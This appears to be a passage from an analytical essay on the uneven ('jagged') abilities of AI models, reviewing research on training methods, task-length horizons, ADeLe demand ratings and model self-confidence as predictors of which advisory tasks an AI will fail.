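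The least realistic assumption is probably that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. People write more about common tasks, so training data may be densest where demand is highest. If 80% of the traffic on the bridge were on the short spans, the average span in use would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, which is less than 5, so the paradox would work in reverse. Advisory work might be an exception, because clients often pay for advice when their situation is unusual. Finding out which effect is larger would require a record of real requests.

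### What training rewards

If developers' choices determine where the gaps are, their training methods should help explain jaggedness. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes how these methods changed. At the start of 2025, laboratories trained a model first to predict text, then on example answers, and finally on human ratings, which can reward an answer for being convincing. During 2025 they added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding puzzles, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Karpathy writes that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

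Karpathy argues that models become much more capable in and around areas where answers are easy to check. This could explain why a model does better at one task than at another that seems equally hard to an adviser. A program can check the calculation of a client's tax bill, but it cannot easily check a judgement about which of a dozen interviewees to believe, so a model probably gets less useful practice at making that judgement. His argument also suggests asking, before running a model, whether a program could mark the answer.

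This is a practitioner's observation, not the result of a controlled comparison. It also cannot explain the original finding, because GPT-4 failed the brand case in 2023 and, according to Karpathy, verifiable rewards became a standard stage of training only in 2025. These rewards may have changed the shape of a frontier that was already jagged.

Shu and Wei (2026) offer a more general theory in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. They treat training as a limited budget of adjustments to a model and calculate what share of each adjustment goes towards each ability. An ability that counts for little in the training objective receives a small share and improves slowly, unless it overlaps with one that receives more.

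Shu and Wei claim to prove that uneven shares of training effort produce uneven abilities, but the proof has a gap. They assume only that the gain from each unit of effort lies between a lower and an upper limit. If those limits are 1 and 2 points, an ability that receives one unit and another that receives two could both gain 2 points. Uneven training may well explain much of the jaggedness in real models, but the theorem doesn't establish this, and the paper reports no experiments.

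### An artificial task with known steps

In a large model, it is hard to tell which intermediate results a task requires and whether the model has computed them. Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by training small networks of about 40,000 parameters each on an artificial task in which every step was known.

In each round, the network sees a board of four records, and each record adds an amount to one of five slots. The board is classed as low, neutral or high according to the total in slot 1. A high board switches a hidden setting on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the probability that the next board will be low, neutral or high. The correct probabilities are ½, ¼ and ¼ when the setting is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. To get them right, the network needs information about the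 slot-1 total and a memory of earlier boards, but training rewards only the final prediction.

Three networks trained in this way had average errors of 0.0003 bits or less, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that uses only the current board. But when Tsiokos tested them on histories he had constructed, their worst errors were about 0.25 in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. That is also the distance between the correct probabilities for "on" and those for "off", so a network that was almost perfect on average could be as wrong as if it had mistaken one for the other.

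Tsiokos then tested whether a simple classifier could recover the totals from the networks' internal states. It recovered the slot-1 total on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the four slots that don't affect the prediction, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a version of the task where any slot could affect the prediction, it recovered all five totals on 88–95% of boards. The networks seem to have learned little beyond the parts of the calculation that training required.

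Their mistakes clustered around the cutoffs between categories. In a later set of three networks, 57 of 58, 289 of 328 and 87 of 87 misread boards had slot-1 totals next to a cutoff, compared with about 4% of all possible boards. Boards with totals of 12 and 13 look almost the same, but 12 counts as low and 13 as neutral.

Professional work has many cutoffs, such as the turnover at which a business must register for a tax. A case close to a cutoff might be riskier for an AI than it looks, though Tsiokos didn't test language models or professional tasks.

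He also found that a network can have the right intermediate result and still fail to use it properly:

- Some networks had also learned to output the totals, but had no direct connection from that output to the prediction. Adding the connection and letting it train cut the number of misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39.
- Networks that received the exact totals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own input. When they received the same totals as fractions, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
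- Three networks that computed the totals perfectly on 1,555 test cases got only 393, 5 and 518 right after a single further training step that rewarded only the prediction.

Tsiokos used the same training data on both sides of these comparisons, so gaps in the data cannot explain the differences. Gans's model could still describe the resulting pattern of errors, since he doesn't commit to one explanation of what makes an AI reliable at a given point. But the experiments suggest filling gaps in the data would not fix every failure.

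The study has only three runs per condition, and their results often differ widely. Its constructed tests show that failures exist but not how often they would occur in ordinary use. Even after further training on long histories, the networks failed on 42 of the 162 histories that Tsiokos examined, and he could not explain 19 of those failures. Whether large language models fail for the same reasons is unknown.

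### Whether scale removes the problem

Gans represents a larger or better-trained model by a higher density of known points. Doubling the number of pylons on his bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span falls from 5 to 2.5 metres and the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.4, but she still spends 80% of her time on the long spans. When the points are random, doubling their density λ halves the mean error, but the gaps vary just as much relative to their mean. Gans concludes that scaling does not remove jaggedness.

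This is true of relative unevenness, but users with a fixed standard care about how many tasks fail it. In the table above, two doublings from R = 1 reduce the share of tasks on which the AI does net harm from 39% to 1%. So on Gans's own assumptions, scale removes most of these failures for any fixed set of tasks and stakes. Users who can tolerate only a tenth of the error need ten times the density to get the same result.

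Scale would help less if it left some gaps unfilled. Gans notes that hard regions can persist if coverage is systematically thinner in some areas, and Shu and Wei predict that a larger model trained on the same narrow objective will stay uneven. Developers could instead fill the worst gaps first. In Gans's model, a new point in the middle of an 8-metre span reduces the mean error 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-metre span. But both points would raise the score equally on a test with one question per gap, so developers who aim for a high score have little reason to prefer the long span.

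Some evidence suggests that real progress is uneven. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares newer open-weight models with accuracy ceilings estimated from an older public leaderboard. The newer models stayed within the ceilings on most tasks, but several exceeded the ceiling for the hardest level of a mathematics test. This fits Karpathy's account, since mathematical answers are easy to check, although the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

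Ethan Mollick argues in *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, that better models may change the frontier's shape "but jaggedness remains". He says that memory has hardly improved, and that one such weakness can prevent AI from doing a whole job. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, also expects capabilities to stay extremely uneven. BCG claims that they have become more jagged, citing AI's improvement at writing code while software engineers still handle design trade-offs and accountability. This evidence shows uneven progress within one profession, but doesn't show that the frontier as a whole is more jagged.

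Steady progress can move a task across the frontier abruptly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring, because smoother measures of the same models improve gradually. Suppose a piece of advice requires 20 independent steps, all of which must be right. Raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 95% to 99% raises the chance of correct advice from 12% to 36% to 82%. At 90% accuracy per step, a task with only two such steps would already succeed 81% of the time, so two tasks that use the same skills can cross the frontier at different times.

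As failures become rarer, they become harder to find. At R = 1 in Gans's model, someone who checks ten random tasks will almost certainly find at least one where the AI does net harm. At R = 4, they have a 90% chance of finding none. A firm might then reasonably conclude that the AI is safe to use for everything. But if it handed over 1,000 tasks a year, about 11 would fall outside the frontier, and the firm couldn't tell which from its ten checks.

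## Predicting success from the features of a task

To decide which tasks to check, a firm needs a feature of each task that it can observe before the model runs. The simplest is how long the task would take a skilled person. More elaborate methods rate the knowledge and reasoning a task requires and compare those ratings with the model's past results. Both approaches predict success much better than chance on exam questions and software tasks. There is little evidence for advisory work, and there are good reasons to expect them to predict less well there.

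### How long the task would take a person

The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to *BRIDGE*, METR's dataset has 170 tasks, ranging from single actions on a computer to research engineering. Each task is labelled with the time it takes a person who knows the field but has no background on that particular job. METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

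The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of time. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon, the success probability is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the leading models in BRIDGE, with horizons of about two hours at 50% and 40 minutes at 80%, k is about 1.26. Their curve reaches 90% at about 21 minutes and 99% at about 3 minutes. A firm that can accept only one error in a hundred would therefore have to restrict such a model to very short jobs, even though the model does two-hour jobs half the time. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, since it depends on a part of the curve where there are few failures to fit.

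Newer models have much longer horizons. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and one model has already reached that limit. If k stayed the same, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a little over five hours and 99% of tasks that take about 25 minutes. The ratio between any two of these horizons depends only on k, so a longer 50% horizon does not by itself reduce it.

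How well task length predicts success also depends on what we count as one task. Consultants without AI took 84 minutes on BCG's shoe project and 38 minutes on the brand case, so ranking the two by length would have wrongly marked the shoe project as harder for GPT-4. If we count the shoe project as 18 separate tasks of about five minutes each, length ranks them correctly.

### Tasks of equal length

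The curve gives an average over all tasks of the same length. How much those tasks differ from each other is a separate question, and BRIDGE has the most direct evidence on it. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from the record of who got what right. Here the test-takers are AI models. The probability that a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b is

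P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is the steepness of that task's curve. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%.

These difficulties come entirely from the models' results. BRIDGE then compares them with the human times for METR's tasks. The logarithm of human time rises roughly linearly with difficulty, with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. The R² is close to a direct measurement of jaggedness, because it would be 1 if people and models found exactly the same tasks hard. Task length cannot predict the remaining 19% of the variation.

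The 19% figure is low partly because the tasks vary so widely. It is easy to guess that a model will do better at a single mouse click than at a day of engineering, but a firm needs to predict which of its two-hour jobs will fail, which is harder. BRIDGE also predicts human times for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, with an R² of only 0.45, although 92.3% of the predictions are within a factor of two of the actual time. A factor of two in time is 0.85 units of difficulty, so with a steepness of 1, a task whose length suggests a 50% chance of success could have a true chance anywhere from 30% to 70%. The comparison also leaves out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, which are the ones most clearly outside the frontier, because their difficulty cannot be estimated reliably.

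BRIDGE can't estimate a task's difficulty until several models have tried it, so its difficulty estimates can't serve as predictions. To use task length as a predictor, somebody must first estimate how long a person would take, and LLMs do this badly. When BRIDGE asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate times from task descriptions, the two models put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On a set of software repairs, their estimates for long jobs were close to those for shorter ones. An advisory firm that bills by the hour may get better estimates from its own timesheets, though these record the hours of people who already know the client, whereas METR's times come from people without that familiarity.

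Length may also matter less for professional work. BRIDGE includes GDPval, a set of tasks that experienced professionals designed to resemble real work in 44 occupations. Success falls more slowly with length on GDPval than on METR's tasks. A flatter curve makes length a weaker guide and shortens the high-reliability horizons. For a two-hour horizon, the 80% horizon is about 39 minutes with a steepness of 1, but about 13 minutes with a steepness of 0.5. This evidence is weak because another LLM judged the GDPval outputs, and errors in its judgement would also flatten the curve. BRIDGE also used its own estimates of the task times, since it had no measured ones.

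A more basic limitation is that BRIDGE gives each model a single ability. Under its formula, a stronger model is at least as likely as a weaker one to succeed on every task. The *ADELE technical blog*, written by a team that developed an alternative, argues that it is inconsistent to describe models as having only one to three underlying abilities and also call them jagged. This is slightly overstated, because a single scale can be jagged relative to people if it puts tasks in a different order from human difficulty. But a single scale can't explain why two models of similar strength fail on different tasks, which matters when choosing between them.

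### Rating what a task demands

The alternative is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues set out the method in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and published it in Nature under the same title in 2026.

ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and identifying relevant information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests, where a model could have memorised it. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A sheet of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, has a higher volume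 than a single addition but needs no more mathematical skill.

The scales run from 0 to "5 or more", and each level is roughly ten times as demanding as the one below. A question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. For level 4, the group would need 10,000 people. Every level has a written description and three example questions. In a well-known psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

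Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The choice of rater doesn't seem to matter much, provided it is a capable model, since the final predictions were almost as accurate when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o.

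### From abilities to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions. The weakest, OpenAI's old Babbage-002, got 10% right, and the strongest, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, got 84%. For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate against the demand level, leaving out questions where some other demand was higher, and fitted a curve. They define the model's ability on that scale as the level at which the curve passes through 50%. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, so it gets about half the questions at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

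An ability, unlike a test score, doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the testers repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The 18 abilities form the model's profile. Larger models have more knowledge, while reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are better at logic and at identifying relevant information. So a profile can suggest whether to use a model for a task, and which one to use.

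The preprint gives a toy example in which a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a task has demands (0, 4, 1, 0) on the same scales. The model is predicted to fail because the task demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. Its surplus ability on the other scales doesn't make up for this.

Zhou and colleagues also give a formula that turns such comparisons into a single number without any training. It uses the logistic function to convert each difference between ability and demand into a probability, then takes a kind of average of the probabilities. For the toy case, the first step gives these values.

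| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The overall prediction depends on how the abilities are averaged. If only the weakest ability counts, the chance of success is 12%, which matches the verdict in the preprint. The ordinary mean gives 67%, and the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, gives 52%. Zhou and colleagues tried three averages on the real questions, and the one that best ranked successes above failures lies between the ordinary and geometric means. In the toy case it gives 57%, so it would predict success with a threshold of 50%.

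The formula is poorly calibrated, so the 57% shouldn't be taken literally, and Zhou and colleagues report no results for a strict weakest-ability rule. Still, prediction is less clear-cut on real questions than in the toy case, because one demand that exceeds the model's ability makes failure more likely but not certain.

### How well the trained assessor does

Zhou and colleagues get better predictions by using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, as an assessor. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and unguessability, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. They train a separate assessor for each of the 15 models on that model's record of right and wrong answers.

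They compared it with two assessors that work from the question's wording. One is also a random forest, but its inputs are word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a small LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to read a question and predict whether the model being assessed will get it right. A much simpler assessor is trained only on GPT-4o's rating of the question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

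The researchers tested each method on familiar questions, new tasks and new benchmarks. For familiar questions, the assessor had trained on other questions from the same tasks. For new tasks, the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data, and for new benchmarks they left out whole benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

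| Assessor's input | Familiar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.747 (0.038) |
| Question text, fine-tuned LLM | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Question text, word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 (0.001) | 0.704 (0.043) | 0.699 (0.090) |

The figures for the two text-based assessors, and ADeLe's calibration error on familiar questions, come from the preprint. The other figures come from the Nature version, whose AUROCs for ADeLe differ from the preprint's by no more than 0.001. Two captions in the Nature supplement appear to swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks, so the table follows the preprint's order.

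On familiar questions, the fine-tuned LLM ranks successes above failures as well as ADeLe does, but ADeLe is better calibrated. ADeLe's assessor also trains in 4 seconds on a laptop chip, while the LLM takes 300 hours on a graphics processor. On unfamiliar material, ADeLe ranks better than the LLM. The embedding assessor performs slightly below chance on new benchmarks, presumably because the words that predicted success in the training questions did not predict it elsewhere.

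Suppose a model fails on 30 of 100 tasks and a firm wants to catch 24 of those failures, even if it misses the other six. If it picked tasks to check at random, it would have to check 80. If an assessor's scores for successes and failures follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.838 reduces this to about 44 tasks, and an AUROC of 0.747 reduces it to about 56.

The average for new benchmarks also doesn't show that predictions are worse for reasoning models than for GPT-4o, which isn't one. In the preprint, the AUROC for GPT-4o falls only from 0.88 on familiar questions to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1 it falls from 0.85 to 0.71, and the other reasoning models end up between 0.68 and 0.73. Zhou and colleagues think assessors do worse on unfamiliar material mainly because the training questions are not diverse enough to cover the possible combinations of demands, and also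 because too few are hard enough to challenge the strongest models. If they are right, more varied and harder questions would help, but for now the lower figures are a better guide to how well ADeLe predicts reasoning models' success on unfamiliar work.

### How many of the ratings matter

On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating has an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for all of ADeLe's ratings. A firm that just had an LLM rate each task's difficulty would therefore get most of the full system's ranking ability on unfamiliar questions, although its probabilities would be less accurate.

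Zhou and colleagues also tested smaller sets of ratings. An assessor with only the six most useful inputs has an AUROC of 0.811 on familiar questions and 0.742 on new benchmarks, where the other thirteen add almost nothing. The most useful input is a rating of how much the question requires a person to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, followed by unguessability. Volume, the scale closest to METR's measure, ranks eighth, but this is weak evidence about tasks that take hours, since most benchmark questions are short.

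The assessor still scores 0.742 on familiar questions when given only atypicality, volume and unguessability. These three inputs mostly describe how the question was set and whether the model may have seen it before, and give almost no information about the abilities the question requires. The assessor's score falls to 0.644 on new benchmarks, which suggests that much of what it learns is specific to particular tests.

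No assessor could reach an AUROC of 1 on these questions, because a model can pass a multiple-choice question by luck, fail a question it usually gets right, or lose a mark to a grading error. Zhou and colleagues mention another source of error that is directly relevant to jaggedness. A model can answer two phrasings of a question differently, yet the phrasings would normally receive the same ratings, so ADeLe can't predict these failures, however good the raters are.

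How predictable a model is can matter as much as how often it succeeds. PredictaBoard, which Pacchiardi and others introduced in 2025, is a benchmark that scores a model and its assessor together. Suppose one model succeeds on 90% of tasks but nobody can predict which ones, and another succeeds on 80% with an assessor that identifies every failure in advance. A firm that tolerates errors on at most 5% of the tasks it hands over can't use the first model without checking its output, but it can give the second model 80% of its work.

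### From exam questions to advice

Zhou and colleagues took questions from AI benchmarks and human exams, including the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. One question asks how a student who is suing her university in federal court should serve the defendants, and offers nine possible answers. Both GPT-4o and human raters rated it level 5 for knowledge of the social sciences, yet GPT-4o answered it correctly. A real client would not supply nine options, and might first need advice on whether to sue.

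Few of the questions demand much verbal expression or understanding of other people, because AI benchmarks seldom test either. Only about 300 involve understanding other people. An adviser needs both abilities to write a memo that a particular client will act on, so the assessor has little data on some of the demands that matter most in advisory work.

Unguessability would also lose its value as a predictor, because nearly all advisory work is open-ended, whereas exams mix questions that have four options with questions that have none. The loss may be small, since an assessor without unguessability, atypicality and volume still has an AUROC of 0.827 on familiar questions and 0.731 on new benchmarks. However, that assessor was predicting success on a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions, and its other inputs may have partly revealed each question's format.

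The variety of the questions probably raises the AUROC too. Some of the 20 benchmarks are easy and others contain olympiad mathematics, so an assessor can raise its AUROC by predicting that a model will do better on the easy ones. A tax practice whose jobs all look moderately difficult would have fewer pairs of tasks that are easy to rank, so the AUROC within one kind of work could be well below the figures in the table.

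A firm could avoid these problems by training an assessor on its own work, but then it would need to know which outputs were right. Exam questions come with answers, so a computer can grade 16,108 of them quickly. A partner might need an hour to judge each memo, or 1,000 hours for 1,000 memos. The results would apply only to the model that wrote the memos, so the firm would have to start again when it changed models.

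Zhou and colleagues reduce this burden by using a selection of 6,179 questions, which gives nearly the same ability profiles. They also cite earlier work in which assessors shared information across models, so that each new model needed fewer graded answers. In their own test, however, an assessor trained on all 15 models at once did no better than assessors trained on each model separately, even with 15 times as much data. A firm would still need at least hundreds of graded memos, and nobody has shown how few would be enough.

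ADeLe's predictions are also less useful when a firm needs very high reliability. On new benchmarks, its predicted probabilities differ from the observed success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. This hardly matters to a firm with a threshold of 70%. But if a firm needs 99% reliability for a tax opinion, a gap of 4 points could make a task with a 95% chance of success look safe, and the firm would then see five times as many errors as it had planned for. The gap may be smaller for the most confident predictions, but the firm would have to check that on its own work.

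The hardest problem to fix is that the rater may not be able to see what makes a task difficult. An exam question usually contains everything needed to judge its demands. In advisory work, the difficulty can lie in documents that seem straightforward until someone compares them, as with the interview notes in BCG's brand case. A rater who read only the instructions would see an ordinary request for a recommendation. An LLM that read all the files might still miss the conflict between them, for the same reason that a model doing the task would.

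A more careful rater would notice the conflict and give the task a high rating, but only after doing much of the analysis. Without doing that analysis, someone who knows the kind of work can often say that the client's files come from several people with different interests, or that the figures have misled advisers before. A firm can easily record these features, which ADeLe's scales don't include. Only advisory firms have the data to test whether they predict failure better than a general difficulty rating.

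## Predicting success from the model's own confidence and consistency

People who rate a task from outside may miss what makes it hard, but the model's own answers might show signs of trouble. A firm can ask the model for its chance of success before it starts or after it finishes, or run the task several times and see whether the answers agree. Each of these signals can predict success better than chance. Newer models are much better at estimating how often they succeed, but not reliably better at identifying the tasks they fail, which a firm needs to know to decide what to check.

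### What each signal costs

A forecast before the attempt takes one short request, and it is the only one of these signals available before the model does the work. Confidence stated afterwards requires a full run. It can reflect what happened during the run, such as a file that would not open, but by then the output is finished and somebody may already have read it. Measuring agreement requires several full runs and a comparison of their outputs.

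For advisory work, a signal that arrives only after the run can still be useful. Suppose one run costs $5 and an hour of a partner's time costs $500. It would be worth paying $25 for five runs if they showed which memos could go out without an hour of the partner's time. The signal is much less useful if the run itself can do damage, for example by emailing a client or submitting a tax return.

### Forecasts before the answer

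The 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested whether a model can learn to forecast its own success. Anthropic's researchers had a model answer each question many times and marked the answers. They then trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that its answer would be right, which the paper called P(IK). The estimates worked well on questions like those in the training set, but they carried over only partly to other kinds of question, where they were poorly calibrated.

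P(IK) also rose when the researchers put a relevant source document in the prompt. That rise is justified if the document contains the answer. But the spreadsheet in BCG's brand case was relevant and suggested the wrong conclusion, so it might have raised a forecast of this kind without making a correct answer more likely.

Later researchers looked for the same information inside models that had not been trained to make forecasts. When a model reads a question, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *No Answer Needed* (2025) recorded these in three families of open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after each model had read a question but before it began to answer. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the answer would be right. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of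 factual questions, where they predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, but they did poorly on mathematical reasoning.

The poor result on mathematics probably matters more for advice than the good one on trivia. A model has either stored a fact or not before it starts to answer, but whether a long analysis comes out right depends partly on steps the model has not yet taken. The activations beforehand may contain little trace of those steps.

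Most firms couldn't use a probe. Rabanser and colleagues point out that customers who reach models like GPT-4 or Claude through an interface can't see the activations. A firm that ran an open model on its own computers could train a probe, but it would have too few graded memos, the same problem as with ADeLe.

Any firm can ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they would complete than to those they would fail, though Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they went along.

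Kaddour and colleagues found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on software tasks but succeeded on only 22%. Forecasts made before the attempt tended to rank successes above failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the difference was not always statistically significant. A plausible-looking attempt can mislead its reviewer, as in the dark-mode example. Calibration was best when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. A firm that wants the model to review the memo should therefore probably ask it what is wrong with the memo.

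### Confidence after the attempt

The broadest recent evidence on stated confidence comes from a Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which an agent has to find by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench (tau-bench), an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under the airline's rules and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

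After each run, the model was given the full record of its own work and asked for its confidence from 0 to 100. For GAIA, it was told to consider whether it had found clear information, met any errors or checked the answer against several sources. This method was chosen because it is the only one available to ordinary users of the leading models. The study therefore tests only confidence stated after an attempt, not forecasts made beforehand.

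These τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Those pages report calibration as 1 minus the calibration error, and the table converts it back to the error.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
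| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 |

The calibration error fell by more than 80% from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers are getting better at training overconfidence out of models. A simpler explanation for these three rows is that the newer models were right more often, while average confidence barely changed. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its success rate plus its calibration error, which gives about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. This can't fully explain the results on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

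The AUROC also rises down the table, but it is much less certain. The three success rates are 62, 47 and 16 out of 78, so they appear to come from three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5 failed on only 16 of those runs, so even if we treat every run as independent, its true AUROC could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.85. The paper's plots for τ-bench are less encouraging than the 0.72. They show how accuracy changes when a model is allowed to skip the tasks it is least confident about. For most models, this helped no more than skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

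GAIA is more informative because it has more tasks. GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 62.8% on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page, with a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.76. Across the 15 agents in Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the results page for GAIA, the calibration error ranges from 0.03 to 0.62 and the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.80, with a median AUROC of 0.75. ADeLe's assessor achieved about the same AUROC as that median on new benchmarks without running the model, although the tasks and models were different.

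The most accurate agent on GAIA succeeds on 79.2% of runs but has the lowest AUROC, 0.57. In the earlier example of a firm that wants to catch 24 of 30 failures among 100 tasks, this AUROC would reduce the checks needed from 80 to about 75. The least accurate agent succeeds on 12.9% of runs and has an AUROC of 0.73. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination on GAIA has not noticeably improved over time and has worsened in some of the newest models.

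Perhaps weaker agents more often fail visibly, such as when a page won't load or a search finds nothing. The confidence prompt covers exactly these problems. A stronger agent gets past them, so more of its failures would be misreadings that it doesn't notice either at the time or afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but the brand case would fit it, since nothing visibly goes wrong when a model overlooks a remark in an interview.

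Rabanser and colleagues explain the contrast between the benchmarks differently. In τ-bench, an agent has a limited set of possible actions and a customer who may react if something is wrong. In GAIA, the agent works on the open web, where difficulties are harder to anticipate. By that reasoning, advisory work is probably closer to GAIA, and a client may not react until months after the advice.

For most of these agents, stated confidence is also a poor source of probabilities. For 12 of the 15, forecasting the agent's overall GAIA success rate on every task would have given a better Brier score than using the agent's own confidence. A firm with good records could calculate that rate itself and would need the model's confidence only for ranking tasks, where the best agents reach 0.80.

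Better processing of the confidence scores may not help much with ranking. Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, a third-party table of results on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, lists a calibration error of 0.031 for a method called HTC, against 0.656 for stated confidence. HTC's AUROC, which measures ranking, is still weak at 0.644, against 0.614 for stated confidence.

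Humanity's Last Exam also shows how the choice of questions can exaggerate overconfidence. When the exam launched in 2025, Scale AI reported that models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. But the exam excluded questions that leading models could answer. Even a model that is well calibrated in ordinary use would look overconfident on questions chosen because models get them wrong.

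### Consistent success and consistent failure

The outcome consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If a task's success rate is p, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)², and the score is the mean of this value over tasks. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if only three do.

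| Successes in five runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

A task that an agent fails every time has an outcome consistency of 1, the same as a task it completes every time. On GAIA, the most and least accurate agents both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. An agent that is right on only 12.9% of runs would score at least 0.55 even if it were equally likely to succeed on every task, because so many of its runs fail.

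The score also looks better with fewer runs, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. If every task were a coin flip, the true consistency would be 0, but the expected score would be 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three.

Somebody has to mark every run to calculate this score, so it can't predict which of tomorrow's memos will be wrong. But it does help show whether failures are predictable at all. For the most accurate agent on GAIA, a consistency of 0.84 means that p(1 − p) averages 0.04 over the tasks, or about 0.05 after correcting for having only five runs. The agent fails on 20.8% of runs. If it fails a task once, the chance that it will fail again on a fresh run is therefore about 1 − 0.05/0.208, or 76%.

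So most of this agent's failures happen because something about the task makes it fail repeatedly, rather than by chance. Its own confidence hardly reflects this (AUROC 0.57). A better predictor should be possible in principle, though it might need information that neither the agent nor the firm has before somebody checks the answer.

### Agreement between answers

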